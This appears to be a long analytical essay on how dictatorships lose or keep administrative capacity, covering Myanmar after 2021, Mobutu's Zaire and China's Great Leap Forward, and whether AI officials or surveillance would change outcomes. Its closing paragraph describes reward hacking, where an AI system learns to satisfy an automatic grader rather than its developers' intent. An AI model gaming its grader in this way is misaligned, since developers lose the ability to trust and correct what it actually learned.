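Elections ran from December 2025 to January 2026. The authorities had dissolved Aung San Suu Kyi's party, about a fifth of townships did not vote, and the army's party won easily. Min Aung Hlaing then became president. Neighbouring governments have only partly accepted the change. Myanmar Now's *Myanmar’s Min Aung Hlaing remains barred from ASEAN summit despite assuming presidency* (2026) reports that ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, still kept him out of its November summit. Myanmar's seat at the United Nations has been in dispute since the coup. The World Bank's *Myanmar’s Economy Shows Tentative Stabilization but Fuel Shock Intensifies Pressures* (2026) reports that the economy shrank by another 2% in the year to March 2026 and that output remained well below its level before 2021.

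Almost six years after the coup, the army still holds the capital and the government buildings. A ruler can evidently survive for years with a badly damaged administration. Anyone who argues that strikes make a country impossible to hold has to explain why the strike in Myanmar did not.

### What caused the collapse

The strike was only one of several causes of Myanmar's economic decline. Growth had already slowed from 6.8% in 2019 to an estimated 1.7% in 2020 as Covid spread. In July 2021 the World Bank forecast that the economy would shrink by 18% that year, and more than three-quarters of the firms in a June survey said the coup had hurt them more than the pandemic's second wave. But the forecast covers everything that followed the coup, including gunfire, internet shutdowns and a third wave of Covid, and nobody has isolated the strike's share of the decline.

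The banking crisis offers the best chance to separate the strike's effects from other causes, because it continued after bank staff returned to work. Clerks and back-office workers had stopped the banking system in February. Most large banks had reopened by June, but queues remained because depositors no longer trusted the banks and wanted cash, gold or dollars. The central bank was withholding private banks' reserves and could not print enough banknotes, because the foreign supplier of banknote materials had suspended its contract. Sanctions added to customers' worries, and the banks had entered the crisis with many bad loans. The strike therefore explains most of the first few weeks of the crisis but much less of what came later.

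In March 2021 the state collected only 2% of what it billed for electricity in Yangon and 3% in Mandalay, and its monthly electricity income was about $60 million lower than before the coup. The World Bank attributes this partly to missing meter readers and bill collectors and partly to customers who refused to pay, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Shops also stopped attaching the stamps that show they have paid sales tax, sometimes at the customer's request. The army could bear the loss of tax revenue more easily than most governments, since taxes normally supply only about 30% of public revenue and state energy companies about half.

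The strike probably did most of the early damage to health care, because so many staff walked out. The army made it worse by jailing doctors and attacking clinics. Donors also withdrew money overnight to avoid subsidising the regime, according to *Assessing the role of non-state actors in health service delivery*, and many charities suspended their clinics. *The Myanmar military coup*, a paper on tropical diseases, points out that earlier military governments had left the health system weak. The pandemic had closed schools for most of a year before any teacher went on strike.

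Armed resistance mattered most for local administration. Ward offices first closed because of the strike, but by the summer of 2021 administrators were resigning because other administrators had been shot. The towns fell later, in battle, many after ethnic armies began a coordinated offensive in October 2023. The army might have lost those towns even with a full civil service. But striking officials helped the army's rivals govern. Striking doctors and lecturers ran much of the NUG's health and education work, and about 300 police defectors formed a new police force in Kayah State.

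### Whether AI could have done the strikers' jobs

A defender of the near-zero-headcount argument could reply that the strikers had power only because the army had nobody to replace them, and that if AI had been ready to take over their work on 2 February, the strikers would have lost their pay and changed very little. This is partly right, but how far it holds depends on the job.

| Strikers | Software could do at once | Needed machines or local records | Needed residents to cooperate |
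|---|---|---|---|
| Bank staff | Payroll, transfers, accounts | Printing and moving banknotes | Leaving savings in the bank |
| Health workers | Advice by phone, ordering supplies | Nursing, surgery, injections | Bringing children to clinics |
| Teachers | Lessons and marking | Looking after young children | Enrolling |
| Rail and port workers | Timetables, customs papers | Driving, loading, track repairs | Leaving the line undamaged |
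| Electricity staff | Calculating bills | Reading meters, repairing lines | Paying |
| Ward and village administrators | Forms and letters | Accurate registers of people and land | Reporting births, moves and land sales |

AI would have helped the army most in the banks. Payroll and interbank transfers are routine digital work, and a capable system with access to the accounts could have kept both going from the first morning. That would have prevented much of the damage in February and March, a large gain for the army because Crisis Group thought the movement did the most harm through the banks. However, many of the strikers worked for private banks, so the army would have had to seize those banks' systems or persuade the owners to switch to AI. It would also have needed a working network, but it spent the three months after the coup restricting the internet to hamper its opponents. It later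 exempted banking apps, so it could presumably have protected its own software the same way, though probably not in the first chaotic week.

AI could not have made people trust the banks with their savings. The most promising solution would have been to abolish cash. The central bank said its withdrawal limits were meant to promote digital payments, and a fully digital currency would not have needed banknotes or a foreign supplier. But people could still have sold their kyat for gold, dollars or Thai baht, as many were already doing.

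The army would have needed robots, or equipment installed well before the coup, to do the physical jobs. Smart meters, for example, can do a meter reader's job. They can also disconnect a customer remotely, which would have let the army punish people who refused to pay. This might have worked well against a few holdouts, but when 97 or 98% of the bills in a city go unpaid, cutting everyone off would also shut down the factories. Such equipment is also easy to damage. Resistance groups sabotaged more than 120 mobile phone towers between June and October 2021 and also attacked electricity pylons, according to Crisis Group's *The Deadly Stalemate in Post-coup Myanmar* (2021).

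Replacing teachers and nurses with AI would have achieved little if the public stayed away. AI tutors could have given the lessons, but most pupils had not enrolled, and unions had called for a boycott because they saw the reopened schools as propaganda. Robot nurses could have given the injections, but Crisis Group lists a general loss of trust in regime-run services among the reasons childhood vaccination broke down. Parents who feared an army clinic might have feared one staffed by the army's machines just as much. Some of this reluctance would probably have faded, as it did during the Covid wave of July 2021, when people badly needed oxygen and hospitals reopened with little public protest.

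The argument is most evenly balanced in village administration. Unlike village administrators, software can't resign for health reasons or be frightened by the shooting of colleagues. AI can also do part of an informer's job. By 2026 the army had connected AI-enabled cameras to databases of identity records and biometric data, which greatly expanded its ability to monitor people and identify opponents, according to ACLED's *State repression increases under Myanmar military's new leadership*. But the cameras are mostly in towns and only recognise people who walk past them. They don't record who has inherited a field or which son has left for Thailand. When the army began conscripting young people in 2024, it still needed village administrators to draw up the lists. RFA reported that administrators in one western township told officers they could not do it, and the young people they were supposed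 to list were already avoiding them.

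## Zaire under Mobutu: the decay of an administration under personal rule

Unlike Myanmar's army, which lost much of its civil service within weeks of taking power, Mobutu Sese Seko lost his over about two decades while he stayed in office, without a mass walkout. As army chief, he seized power in November 1965 in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. He renamed the country Zaire in 1971 and ruled it until a rebellion drove him out in May 1997. By then the state still had ministers and officials, but it had largely stopped repairing roads, paying living wages or issuing money that kept its value.

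### What kind of regime it was

Political scientists call a dictatorship personalist when one person controls appointments and policy and no party, army or royal house can overrule him. An extreme version is the sultanistic regime. In *Sultanistic Regimes* (1998), H. E. Chehabi and Juan Linz describe the pure type as one where followers obey out of fear and hope of reward, without ideology or devotion to the ruler, and where no rules restrain his use of power. Linz's earlier definition also includes the ruler's private wealth and the public treasury becoming hard to tell apart. Emizet (1997), in *Zaire after Mobutu*, applies this earlier definition to Mobutu. Mobutu did have an official ideology, taught at a party school, but it consisted of his own ideas and so placed no limits on him.

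Nearly everyone agrees that the regime was personalist, but not everyone thinks it was sultanistic from the start. In *Drivers of Change in the Democratic Republic of Congo*, Putzel, Lindemann and Schouten (2008) offer what they call a revisionist reading, in which Mobutu spent his first decade building a state and only then began to live off it. *Rise and Decline of the Congolese State* also describes nine years of state-building before the decline.

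In his early years in power, Mobutu had almost unlimited authority and ran an administration that worked reasonably well by the standards of the region. He took over after five years of secession and civil war. He reduced the number of provinces, posted officials outside their home areas so that they depended on the capital, and nationalised the Belgian copper company that became Gécamines. Putzel and colleagues report that 92% of children enrolled in primary school and that vaccination against childhood diseases reached 95%. After a currency reform in 1967, the economy grew by nearly 5% a year until 1973, and budget deficits averaged only 2% of spending.

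### How the administration came apart

Mobutu kept rivals weak by moving officials in and out of office. Emizet counts 43 government reshuffles between 1965 and 1990, or one every seven months, and about 315 people who headed ministries up to 1993. Many of them fell from favour and later came back. Nguza Karl-i-Bond, a foreign minister, was sentenced to death for treason in 1977 but was prime minister by 1980. He then fled and denounced Mobutu abroad, and later returned to serve as his ambassador in Washington. A minister who expected to lose his post soon, however well he did the job, had good reason to take what he could and little reason to start a project that would take three years.

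On 30 November 1973 Mobutu announced that the state would take over small and medium-sized foreign businesses, including shops, plantations and building firms, and hand them to Zairians. By Emizet's rough estimate, leading party members got 75% of them. Mobutu took plantations and ranches in almost every region, and his holding company soon employed 25,000 people. Few of the new owners had managed anything similar. Many replaced experienced staff with relatives and spent the firms' money on imported luxuries. A year later Mobutu announced that Zaire had broken the record for imports of Mercedes cars.

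Mobutu then told the new owners to give the businesses to the state, and changed his mind three weeks later. In 1975 he offered the former foreign owners up to 40% of their firms back, and in 1976 up to 60%. By then many plantations were abandoned. Revenue from taxes on trade fell sharply in 1974 and never recovered.

Farmers left the official economy too. From 1973 to 1985 the state coffee board paid growers 0.23 zaires a kilogram, which was worth 46 US cents at the start and about 7 at the end. Smugglers were paying 42 cents. The government therefore lost both the coffee and the tax on it, and the police could do little to stop the smuggling along thousands of kilometres of border.

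Mobutu also spent the state's money as his own. From 1972 he personally controlled more than 35% of government spending, according to Emizet, while agriculture, health, public works and other social programmes together got no more than 18%. In 1978, under pressure from Western governments, he let parliament question ministers about their spending. The next year, a parliamentary inquiry found that he had illegally withdrawn $150 million in foreign currency from the central bank. In 1980 he abolished parliament's power to investigate and created a committee of 120 appointees, each earning at least $5,000 a month, when a doctor earned less than $350.

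### The outsider at the central bank

Zaire's creditors tried putting better staff around Mobutu. In 1978 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) sent European officials to take key posts in the central bank and the finance ministry. Their leader, Erwin Blumenthal, had retired from West Germany's central bank. Euromoney's *Erwin Blumenthal is Zaire’s last hope* described him as effectively running Zaire's central bank. He set aside a share of export earnings to pay foreign creditors, and by the end of 1978 he had forced a devaluation of about 37%, according to *Brief Report No.12 2* (2023). He also made businessmen close to the regime repay their bank debts.

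Blumenthal was able, didn't depend on bribes and, as a foreigner, could hardly have made himself president, but he still could not stop Mobutu from taking the bank's money. Mobutu and his family withdrew $231 million between 1977 and 1979, including $95 million in 1979, and Blumenthal resigned in frustration. He later warned creditors in a report, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Corruption charges swirl around Zaire's President Mobutu*, that there was "no - I repeat no - chance" on the horizon of getting their money back.

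### Wages, soldiers and money

Inflation was meanwhile eroding the pay of the people who did the state's daily work. Emizet's index of real wages falls from 100 in 1970 to nearly zero by the late 1980s, and he puts the fall in soldiers' real pay at 99.9%. Because state employees could not live on their salaries, officials charged for almost every public service and soldiers robbed people. Mobutu came close to authorising this in a 1976 speech, when he said, "If you want to steal, steal a little in a nice way."

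Even Mobutu's coercive control was patchy. The secret police grew from 253 people to 45,000 by the end of 1989, and could find and kill opponents. But in 1977 fewer than 2,000 invaders from Angola defeated an army of 25,000 in the copper region, and Moroccan troops had to rescue him. French and Belgian paratroopers rescued him again in 1978. Putzel and colleagues think he had left the army weak because he feared it. In September 1991 badly paid soldiers looted the capital, and the looting spread across the country. Only the presidential guard, which he treated well, was of much use to him.

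The currency collapsed last. Mobutu promised multiparty politics in April 1990, and donors suspended much of their aid later that year, after his forces killed protesters. A cave-in at the Kamoto copper mine also cut Gécamines' output by almost a quarter. Nachega (2005) explains in *Fiscal Dominance and Inflation in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* that the government could by then borrow only from the central bank, which printed the money. The budget deficit averaged 19% of GDP from 1991 to 1994.

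High inflation then reduced the value of taxes, because people pay them some time after the government calculates them. *Zaïre's Hyperinflation, 1990-96* (Beaugrand, 1997) includes this "Tanzi effect" in a model of the crisis. If prices double every month, a tax bill paid three months late is worth an eighth of what it was, so the government has to print more money, and prices rise again.

| | Earlier | Later | Source |
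|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 21% a year, 1965–73 | 53% a year, 1974–82; 23,760% in 1994 | Nachega |
| Revenue as a share of spending | About 98%, 1967–73 | 31% in 1993 | Calculated from Emizet |
| Real wages (1970 = 100) | 100 | Near zero by the late 1980s | Emizet |
| Usable roads | 165,000 km in 1960 | 640 km in 1991 | Emizet |
| Foreign debt | $4 billion in 1979 | Almost $9 billion in 1989 | Emizet |

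The 640 km figure comes from Emizet's field notes and probably counts only roads in decent repair, since lorries and smugglers were still getting around. The wage index is also doubtful in its last years, when official prices and pay meant little, but the direction of both measures is clear.

Mobutu was only partly responsible for this. Oil prices jumped in 1974 and copper prices fell in 1975, and Gécamines supplied about half of state revenue. Nachega attributes the fall in output up to 1982 to both the shocks and the seizures. The fall in copper prices can explain why Zaire became poor, but not why so little of its state was left. Neighbouring Zambia depended on copper at least as much and also became much poorer, yet its government kept functioning, and President Kenneth Kaunda left office after losing an election in 1991.

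### Why a ruler might want mediocre staff

*Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, offers an explanation of bad appointments. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach describes it as the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. A ruler's close aide may have the chance to join a plot. A capable aide is better at judging which plots will succeed, so he knows when he would gain from betrayal. An aide with poor judgement can't tell, so he is safer staying loyal.

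In an example with invented numbers, a ruler gets 100 a year with a mediocre aide and 120 with a capable one, after paying the aide 10 in either case. One plot in four would succeed if the aide joined, and the other three would fail even with his help. An aide who joins a winning plot gets 30. If he joins a losing plot, the ruler has him shot, which the aide counts as −50.

The mediocre aide can't distinguish strong plots from weak ones. Joining would bring him an average of ¼ × 30 + ¾ × (−50) = −30, so he stays loyal and keeps his 10. The capable aide ignores weak plots and joins strong ones. If a plot is certain this year, a ruler with the capable aide has a 75% chance of surviving and expects 0.75 × 120 = 90, less than the 100 he gets with the mediocre one. If the chance of a plot is only one in ten, the capable aide is worth 0.975 × 120 = 117 and the ruler should hire him. The ruler should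 switch to the mediocre aide once the chance of a plot passes two in three.

That calculation counts losing power as zero. If the ruler expects his successors to kill him and counts that as −200, he should prefer the mediocre aide once the chance of a plot exceeds one in four. In a later model, Egorov and Sonin argue that repression makes a plot less likely but makes losing power worse for the ruler, who then cares more about loyalty and makes worse decisions.

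In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), Sonin calls the original a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise estimates. The model partly fits Mobutu. His ethnic group, the Ngbandi, made up less than 3% of the population but supplied all four heads of the security services, and Emizet says that being effective often held an official back. But Mobutu also kept using clever men such as Nguza. Moving ministers every few months let him employ able people without giving them time to build a following, though it harmed the ministries, as did passing over able officials.

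### Evidence from other countries

It is hard to measure whether personal rule generally ruins a civil service. *How Dictatorships Work* (Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, 2018) scores personalism on eight indicators, including whether the ruler chooses top officials himself and controls the security services. A common measure of bureaucratic quality is the International Country Risk Guide's 0-to-4 score, which reflects experts' judgement of whether a civil service is competent and can carry on undisturbed when governments change. A ruler who appoints whomever he likes raises the personalism score and almost automatically lowers the bureaucratic quality score, so part of any correlation between them comes from the definitions. Causation could also run the other way, because a weak civil service is easier to take over.

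Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken avoided the problem of reverse causation in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), though they studied economic growth rather than administration. They examined 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accident, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Growth changed after autocrats died, but they found no clear effect in democracies. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than another adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. Individual autocrats therefore have a large effect on growth, which can be positive.

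Park Chung-hee, who ruled South Korea from 1961 to 1979, is the best-known example. He expanded recruitment of senior officials by examination and gave economic planners real authority, and exports rose from about $40 million to $15 billion a year. In October 1979 the head of his intelligence service shot him dead, which is roughly the danger that Egorov and Sonin describe. Paul Kagame has dominated Rwanda since 1994, and his government makes local officials sign yearly performance contracts. By 2020 about 93% of Rwandan births took place in health facilities. Kagame has a disciplined ruling party, so some scholars would not call his rule purely personal.

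Park and Kagame both had dangerous neighbours and little mineral wealth, so they needed a state that worked. Mobutu had copper, and Western governments would send troops to help him because he opposed the Soviet Union, so he could stay in power for a long time with a bad administration.

### What AI staff would have changed

Suppose Mobutu had had capable and obedient AI in every office from 1973.

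| Cause of decay | Would AI staff remove it? | What it did in Zaire |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of able subordinates | Yes | Constant reshuffles, a weak army |
| Bribe-taking by badly paid staff | Yes, in the jobs AI took over | Public services for sale, lost revenue |
| A ruler who overrides rules | No | The 1973 seizures, sudden reversals |
| A ruler who empties the treasury | Only in part | Worthless wages, printed money |
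| One man who settles every dispute | No | Overlapping offices, later rival governments |
| No successor | Probably not | Nobody able to take over in 1997 |

The first two gains would have been large. With AI that could not plot against him, Mobutu would have had no reason to prefer incompetent ministers or to replace them every seven months. Customs software needs no salary, so the duties would have reached the treasury. AI could also have weakened one motive for looting. Mobutu gave away businesses in 1973 partly to buy the support of politicians, and a ruler with machine soldiers and clerks would need to buy the support of far fewer people.

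Mobutu would still have had his own wishes. In the 1970s he commissioned an 1,800 km power line from the Inga dam to the copper mines, and by 1983 the project had cost $1.5 billion, a fifth of the foreign debt. Young and Turner, in *The Rise and Decline of the Zairian State* (1985), point out that a new dam near the mines would have met their immediate needs for $65 million. Mobutu wanted the mining region to depend on a switch he controlled. Putzel and colleagues say in his defence that holding the country together was a legitimate aim. A good AI adviser would have told him about the cheaper dam, but he would probably have built the line anyway.

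Mobutu went on making the withdrawals after both parliament and Blumenthal objected, so ignorance was not his main problem, though it may have been for China's leaders from 1958 to 1961. At Christmas 1979 he closed the borders, cancelled the larger banknotes and gave private citizens only days to exchange a limited sum each. Many people lost the savings they kept at home, while insiders exchanged as much as they liked. AI could have run that operation far more efficiently, but people would have had just as much reason to distrust the currency afterwards.

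It is harder to judge whether AI could have settled disputes. Mobutu gave several offices overlapping powers so that only he could decide between them. He could have let AI decide instead, and it might have been quick and fair. But a mining company or a bank would have valued this only if he accepted rulings he disliked, and an obedient system would have had to let him overrule it.

Egorov and Sonin (2024), in *Authoritarian Institutions*, call succession a nearly unsolvable problem in a personal dictatorship. A ruler needs an heir to reassure his supporters, but an heir with real power may not wait for him to die. With AI, a ruler could arrange for machines to obey a named heir after him, but codes that handed over the whole army at his death would give the heir an even stronger reason to hasten it. Egorov and Sonin describe established ruling parties, such as Mexico's before 1994, as a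 solution, because the party outlasts the ruler. Mobutu had a ruling party, but he had never let it become more than an extension of himself. He was ill with cancer when Rwanda and Uganda backed a rebellion in 1996, and his regime fell within months.

Mobutu's freedom to take money from the treasury and the central bank probably did the most damage, because so much else followed from it. It left less to pay staff, who then took bribes, and it helped to create the deficits that the central bank covered by printing money. Inflation then destroyed what remained of wages and taxes. The 1973 seizures come second, because they wrecked trade and farming just before the copper price fell. The lack of a successor mattered at the end, when there was little left to inherit. Corrupt clerks and mediocre ministers made everything worse, but the Blumenthal episode suggests that replacing them would not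 have been enough. Blumenthal could refuse, complain to the IMF and resign, whereas an obedient AI in his job would have transferred the $95 million when Mobutu asked.

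## China, 1958 to 1961: what a ruler is told and whether AI would tell him more

Mobutu knew what he was doing to Zaire's central bank, but China's leaders were much less well informed during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise China rapidly and organise its peasants into huge communes. For several months they believed the country had nearly twice as much grain as it did, and they took food from villages on that basis. An AI clerk might seem an obvious cure for this kind of mistake because it has no career to protect.

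### How the grain figures grew

The exaggeration began with targets. In October 1957 Mao called for grain output to reach 2,000 catties, or one tonne, per person within five years, according to Chinese History for Teachers' *Great Leap Forward Overview (大跃进)*. The next year the central government demanded a rise of 60 to 90%. Communes reported their harvests to counties, counties to prefectures and provinces, and provinces to Beijing. At every level, an official who reported an ordinary harvest seemed to have failed, especially if a neighbouring official reported a huge one. He also risked being denounced as a "rightist conservative" or a woman with bound feet, Mao's insult for cautious planners.

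*Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) found that local officials competed to report inflated yields because they wanted to satisfy Mao's wishful thinking. In August 1958 the People's Daily reported that a commune in Macheng county had harvested more than 18 tonnes of rice from a fifteenth of a hectare, about a hundred times a normal yield. Peasants created such fields by digging up nearly ripe rice from many plots and packing it into one.

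In December 1958 the party's Central Committee announced a harvest of 375 million tonnes, compared with 185 million for 1957. According to *The Great Famine*, the upheaval had effectively dismantled the government's statistical service and independent local monitoring, so officials in Beijing added up what local party officials sent them. Small exaggerations at each level could have produced a large error. In a hypothetical case where five levels of officials each added 13.4% to the figure they received, a true harvest of 200 million tonnes would have reached Beijing as 375 million. The government cut its figure for 1958 to 250 million in August 1959, and official statistics now give about 200 million.

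### What the state took from the villages

Villages had to sell grain to the state at prices the state set. Suppose the state wanted 25% of the 1958 harvest and believed the announced total.

| | As announced | As later found |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 375 million tonnes | 200 million tonnes |
| State takes 25% of the announced harvest | 94 million tonnes | 94 million tonnes |
| Share of the harvest taken | 25% | 47% |
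| Left in the countryside | 281 million tonnes | 106 million tonnes |
| Left per rural person (about 550 million people) | 511 kg | 193 kg |

Villages also had to take seed and animal feed from what was left. The 25% is illustrative but close to the share the state took in 1957. State purchases peaked in 1959 at a little under 40% of the national harvest, never reaching 47%, and the state sold some of that grain back to villages that had run short. But by then the harvest had fallen to about 170 million tonnes, partly because communes had moved farm workers into steel-making and construction. Leaders who believed in the surplus had also encouraged farmers to plant less, and the area under grain shrank by about 9% in 1959.

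When collectors found less grain than reported, either the reports were false or peasants were hiding grain. Early in 1959 Mao endorsed the second explanation, and officials searched villages for secret stores. Some peasants did hide grain, which made the wrong explanation easier to believe.

China might have had a famine even without false reports. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, calculate that the countryside kept enough food overall to avoid a severe famine if it had been shared fairly among regions. Unlike in other years, death rates were higher in the rural regions that produced more food per person. They blame a procurement system that took larger shares from productive regions and could not adjust to the current year's harvest. A productive county therefore owed as much grain after a bad harvest as after a good one. Accurate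 reports would have saved people there only if the quotas could change in response.

Meng and colleagues put the number of deaths at 16.5 to 45 million. The Association for Asian Studies' *China's Great Leap Forward* gives about 30 million, or one in twenty Chinese. The encyclopedia article *Great Leap Forward* gives the widest range, 15 to 55 million. The estimates differ so much partly because many deaths went unregistered and researchers disagree about how many people would have died in normal years.

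Mao also heard the truth at least once. In July 1959, during a party conference at Lushan, Defence Minister Peng Dehuai wrote him a letter criticising the exaggeration and the waste. Mao dismissed him and launched a campaign against "rightists", during which, according to Bowdoin College's *Crop Procurement*, anyone who told the truth faced "ruthless struggle". Officials then had even more reason to lie, and the deadliest year of the famine was 1960. Mao's ignorance therefore explains much of what went wrong in 1958 but less of what happened after Lushan.

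### The dictator's dilemma

The economist Ronald Wintrobe described a more general form of this problem, the dictator's dilemma, in 1998. People who fear a ruler avoid saying anything that might displease him, so a more frightening ruler knows less about what they think and has more reason to feel insecure. The usual example is Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Communist leader of Romania, who was executed in December 1989. Four days earlier, he was visibly shocked when a crowd that party officials had assembled for him in Bucharest jeered during his speech.

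In *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) point out that repression also protects a ruler, since secret police can stop unrest before it spreads. They built a model, later published in the American Journal of Political Science, to find out which effect is stronger.

1. The ruler is either popular or unpopular, but neither he nor his opponents know which.
2. Everyone sees a public sign, such as the mood of a rally. Supporters always cheer. People who dislike him may cheer too, and the more repressive the regime, the more likely they are to do so.
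3. The ruler decides whether to mobilise his security forces. This always keeps him in power but has a cost, which is lower in a more repressive state because the forces are already on the payroll.
4. His opponents decide whether to challenge him, which is also costly. They win only if he is unpopular and has not mobilised.

If the crowd jeers, the ruler knows he is unpopular and mobilises, so he faces no dilemma. If it cheers, everyone has to guess how sincere it is. When *p* is the chance that he was popular to begin with and *q* is the chance that an unhappy crowd cheers, the chance that a ruler who is cheered is popular is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

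Suppose *p* is 40%, holding power has a payoff of 1, and a challenge reduces the payoff of the ruler's opponents by 0.3. They will challenge an unmobilised ruler if they think the chance that he is unpopular exceeds 30%. These numbers and the others below are invented.

| Repression | Unhappy crowd cheers | He is popular, given a cheer | Cost of mobilising | What happens after a cheer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
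| Mild | 20% | 77% | 0.9 | Opponents stay at home, and he need not mobilise |
| Moderate | 50% | 57% | 0.6 | He gambles, they challenge, and he loses power 43% of the time |
| Severe | 90% | 43% | 0.2 | He mobilises every time |

The dilemma arises once repression is strong enough that opponents no longer believe the cheering. The ruler can pay for a mobilisation he may not need, or save the money and risk being overthrown, a gamble of the kind Ceaușescu lost. In the moderate case he gambles, because a 57% chance of keeping power is worth more to him than certain power minus the 0.6 it costs to mobilise.

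A partly rigged election can ease the dilemma. In the moderate case, the ruler does best with an election that he always wins if he is popular and wins 57% of the time if he is not. This raises his chance of survival from 57% to 82%. A victory leaves opponents 70% sure that he is popular, just enough to keep them at home. If he rigged the election any more, they would stop believing the result. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025), the published version, adds that such elections may allow a ruler to repress people more.

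Obedient machine forces would make mobilising much cheaper. A ruler who could keep drones over every city at almost no cost would do so every day, as in the severe case, and whether the crowds meant their cheers would hardly matter. AI might therefore remove the danger Wintrobe described without the ruler learning anything new about his people. This supports the coercion claim, but Mao would not have learned how much grain was in the villages from drones over the cities.

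### Disloyal subjects and failing policies

Not knowing who is disloyal is a different problem from not knowing whether a policy works. Ceaușescu misjudged his support, while Mao in 1958 was in little danger of losing power but badly misjudged the harvest. The two problems can call for opposite remedies. Many of the officials who sent Mao false figures were loyal and wanted to please him, and he treated Peng's accurate letter as an attack.

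Putkaradze (2024), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, models the second problem. A ruler has a plan, say for steel or grain, and pushes harder when the country falls short of it. But he sees only the shortfall his advisers admit. If output is 50 million tonnes below plan and they admit to 10, he corrects for 10. They can't easily admit the truth later, because the shortfall would suddenly seem to grow and they would have to explain why. In the model, the ruler has effective control for a few months to a year. Performance then declines over many years, while he still thinks his government is doing a reasonable job.

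Putkaradze matches the model to Soviet grain production from 1928 to 1940. This is a single short series, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that lies never shrink. That assumption is plausible for frightened advisers, and it suggests where AI could help most, since fear of contradicting last month's report would not stop a machine from reporting a shortfall of 50 million tonnes.

### What AI could report without officials

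AI would have been most useful to Mao for physical facts. Satellite images can show how much land farmers have planted and roughly how well the crop is growing, and scales at granaries and railway yards can measure what arrives. AI could read all these records each night and flag a county that claimed its largest harvest ever but loaded no more wagons than the year before. In the invented example of five officials who each add 13.4%, a system that bypassed four of them would have cut the reported harvest from 375 million tonnes to 227 million.

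China is already trying something like this for public security. Valentin Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, reports that the country has 700 million surveillance cameras, one for every two citizens. Two regional systems, around Beijing and Shanghai, can together monitor more than 20% of the population from a pair of screens. Party leaders hope to see events directly, so that local officials can't play down a riot or exaggerate a success, but information from Tibet still passes through layers of officials. In Truex's interview *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the political scientist Molly Roberts says AI might let a government rely less on human informants, whose interests differ from its own.

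But local people can still stage what a camera records. A camera pointed at the crowded rice field in Macheng would have sent genuine pictures of an astonishing crop. A satellite would have done better, because it would also have shown the bare plots around the field.

A government can watch people closely and still misjudge what they will do next. In 2024 tens of thousands of students in Henan province began cycling 65 kilometres to the city of Kaifeng at night. The authorities watched these rides for weeks with drones, cameras and AI but, according to Valentin Weber, were still surprised. They presumably did not know how many more people would join.

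### Repression and the data AI learns from

In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI could make gathering all information in one place an advantage for dictatorships rather than a handicap. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) disputes this. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) restates its case that officials falsify any figure that affects their careers, and that AI that learns from false figures will repeat them. AI also makes its own mistakes, which may compound because fewer people in a dictatorship can openly point them out. Farrell concedes that the 2022 essay offered plausible claims rather than evidence.

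In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang tested a closely related idea on Chinese censorship. He took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site, and scored their political sensitivity with a model that a Chinese social media company had used. He reports that AI became less accurate at censoring as repression increased, because frightened people write fewer of the posts it needs to learn from. The problem was worst in political crises, when people said things they had previously kept to themselves, which the AI had seen few examples of.

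According to Farrell's account of the study, adding more posts from the same censored site made almost no difference to accuracy, but adding posts from Chinese speakers on Twitter, which China does not censor, improved it significantly. The Twitter posts don't solve the problem entirely. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, explains that people inside China use puns and coded phrases that rarely appear abroad, and that human censors still make the final decision in ambiguous cases. In 2022, protesters against Covid lockdowns held up blank sheets of paper, which had no text for the software to read.

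Yang's finding is strong evidence about opinions but provides little evidence about harvests, which can be observed without relying on what people are willing to disclose. Some physical facts, though, can only be reported by people, such as how much grain a family has buried or which of a factory's machines is about to break. An economy depends on a great deal of this scattered knowledge, and fear can suppress it as easily as political opinions.

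Accurate data would not remove every error about loyalty either. Lian, in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, calls one remaining problem the "calibration dilemma". A system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold, and lowering it catches more plotters but also more innocent people. Suppose a country of 50 million people contains 5,000 plotters, and AI classifies 99% of plotters and 99% of everyone else correctly. It would flag 4,950 plotters and about 500,000 innocent people. A ruler with enough machines could watch all of them, but if he arrested them, he would lose many engineers and farmers he needed.

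A ruler who consults AI may also get his own government's propaganda back as advice, because AI models learn from text that includes it. According to Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, the government-backed encyclopedia Baidu Baike has over 27 million entries, while Chinese Wikipedia has 1.3 million. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, trained language software on each encyclopedia and found that it learned very different associations with words such as democracy and freedom. Fortune (2026) describes a later study in Nature that identified more than three million relevant Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a widely available collection of training text. Several older models from OpenAI and Anthropic could complete distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media between 3% and nearly 10% of the time.

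This might not matter much for routine work. In Truex's interview, the political scientist Jennifer Pan says Chinese models perform very well on most tasks that have nothing to do with politics. But she describes asking DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, about visiting part of the Great Wall. When the conversation touched on Mao, the whole chat disappeared, including the ticket information. An AI running a food ministry under similar rules might have trouble reporting a famine.

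### AI that tells people what they want to hear

Developers often train an AI system by having an automatic grader score its answers, then adjusting the system to produce more of what scored well. The system may learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing what the developers intended. This is normally hard to detect, because a system that has learned to satisfy the grader behaves as the developers intended whenever the grader rewards what they intended.

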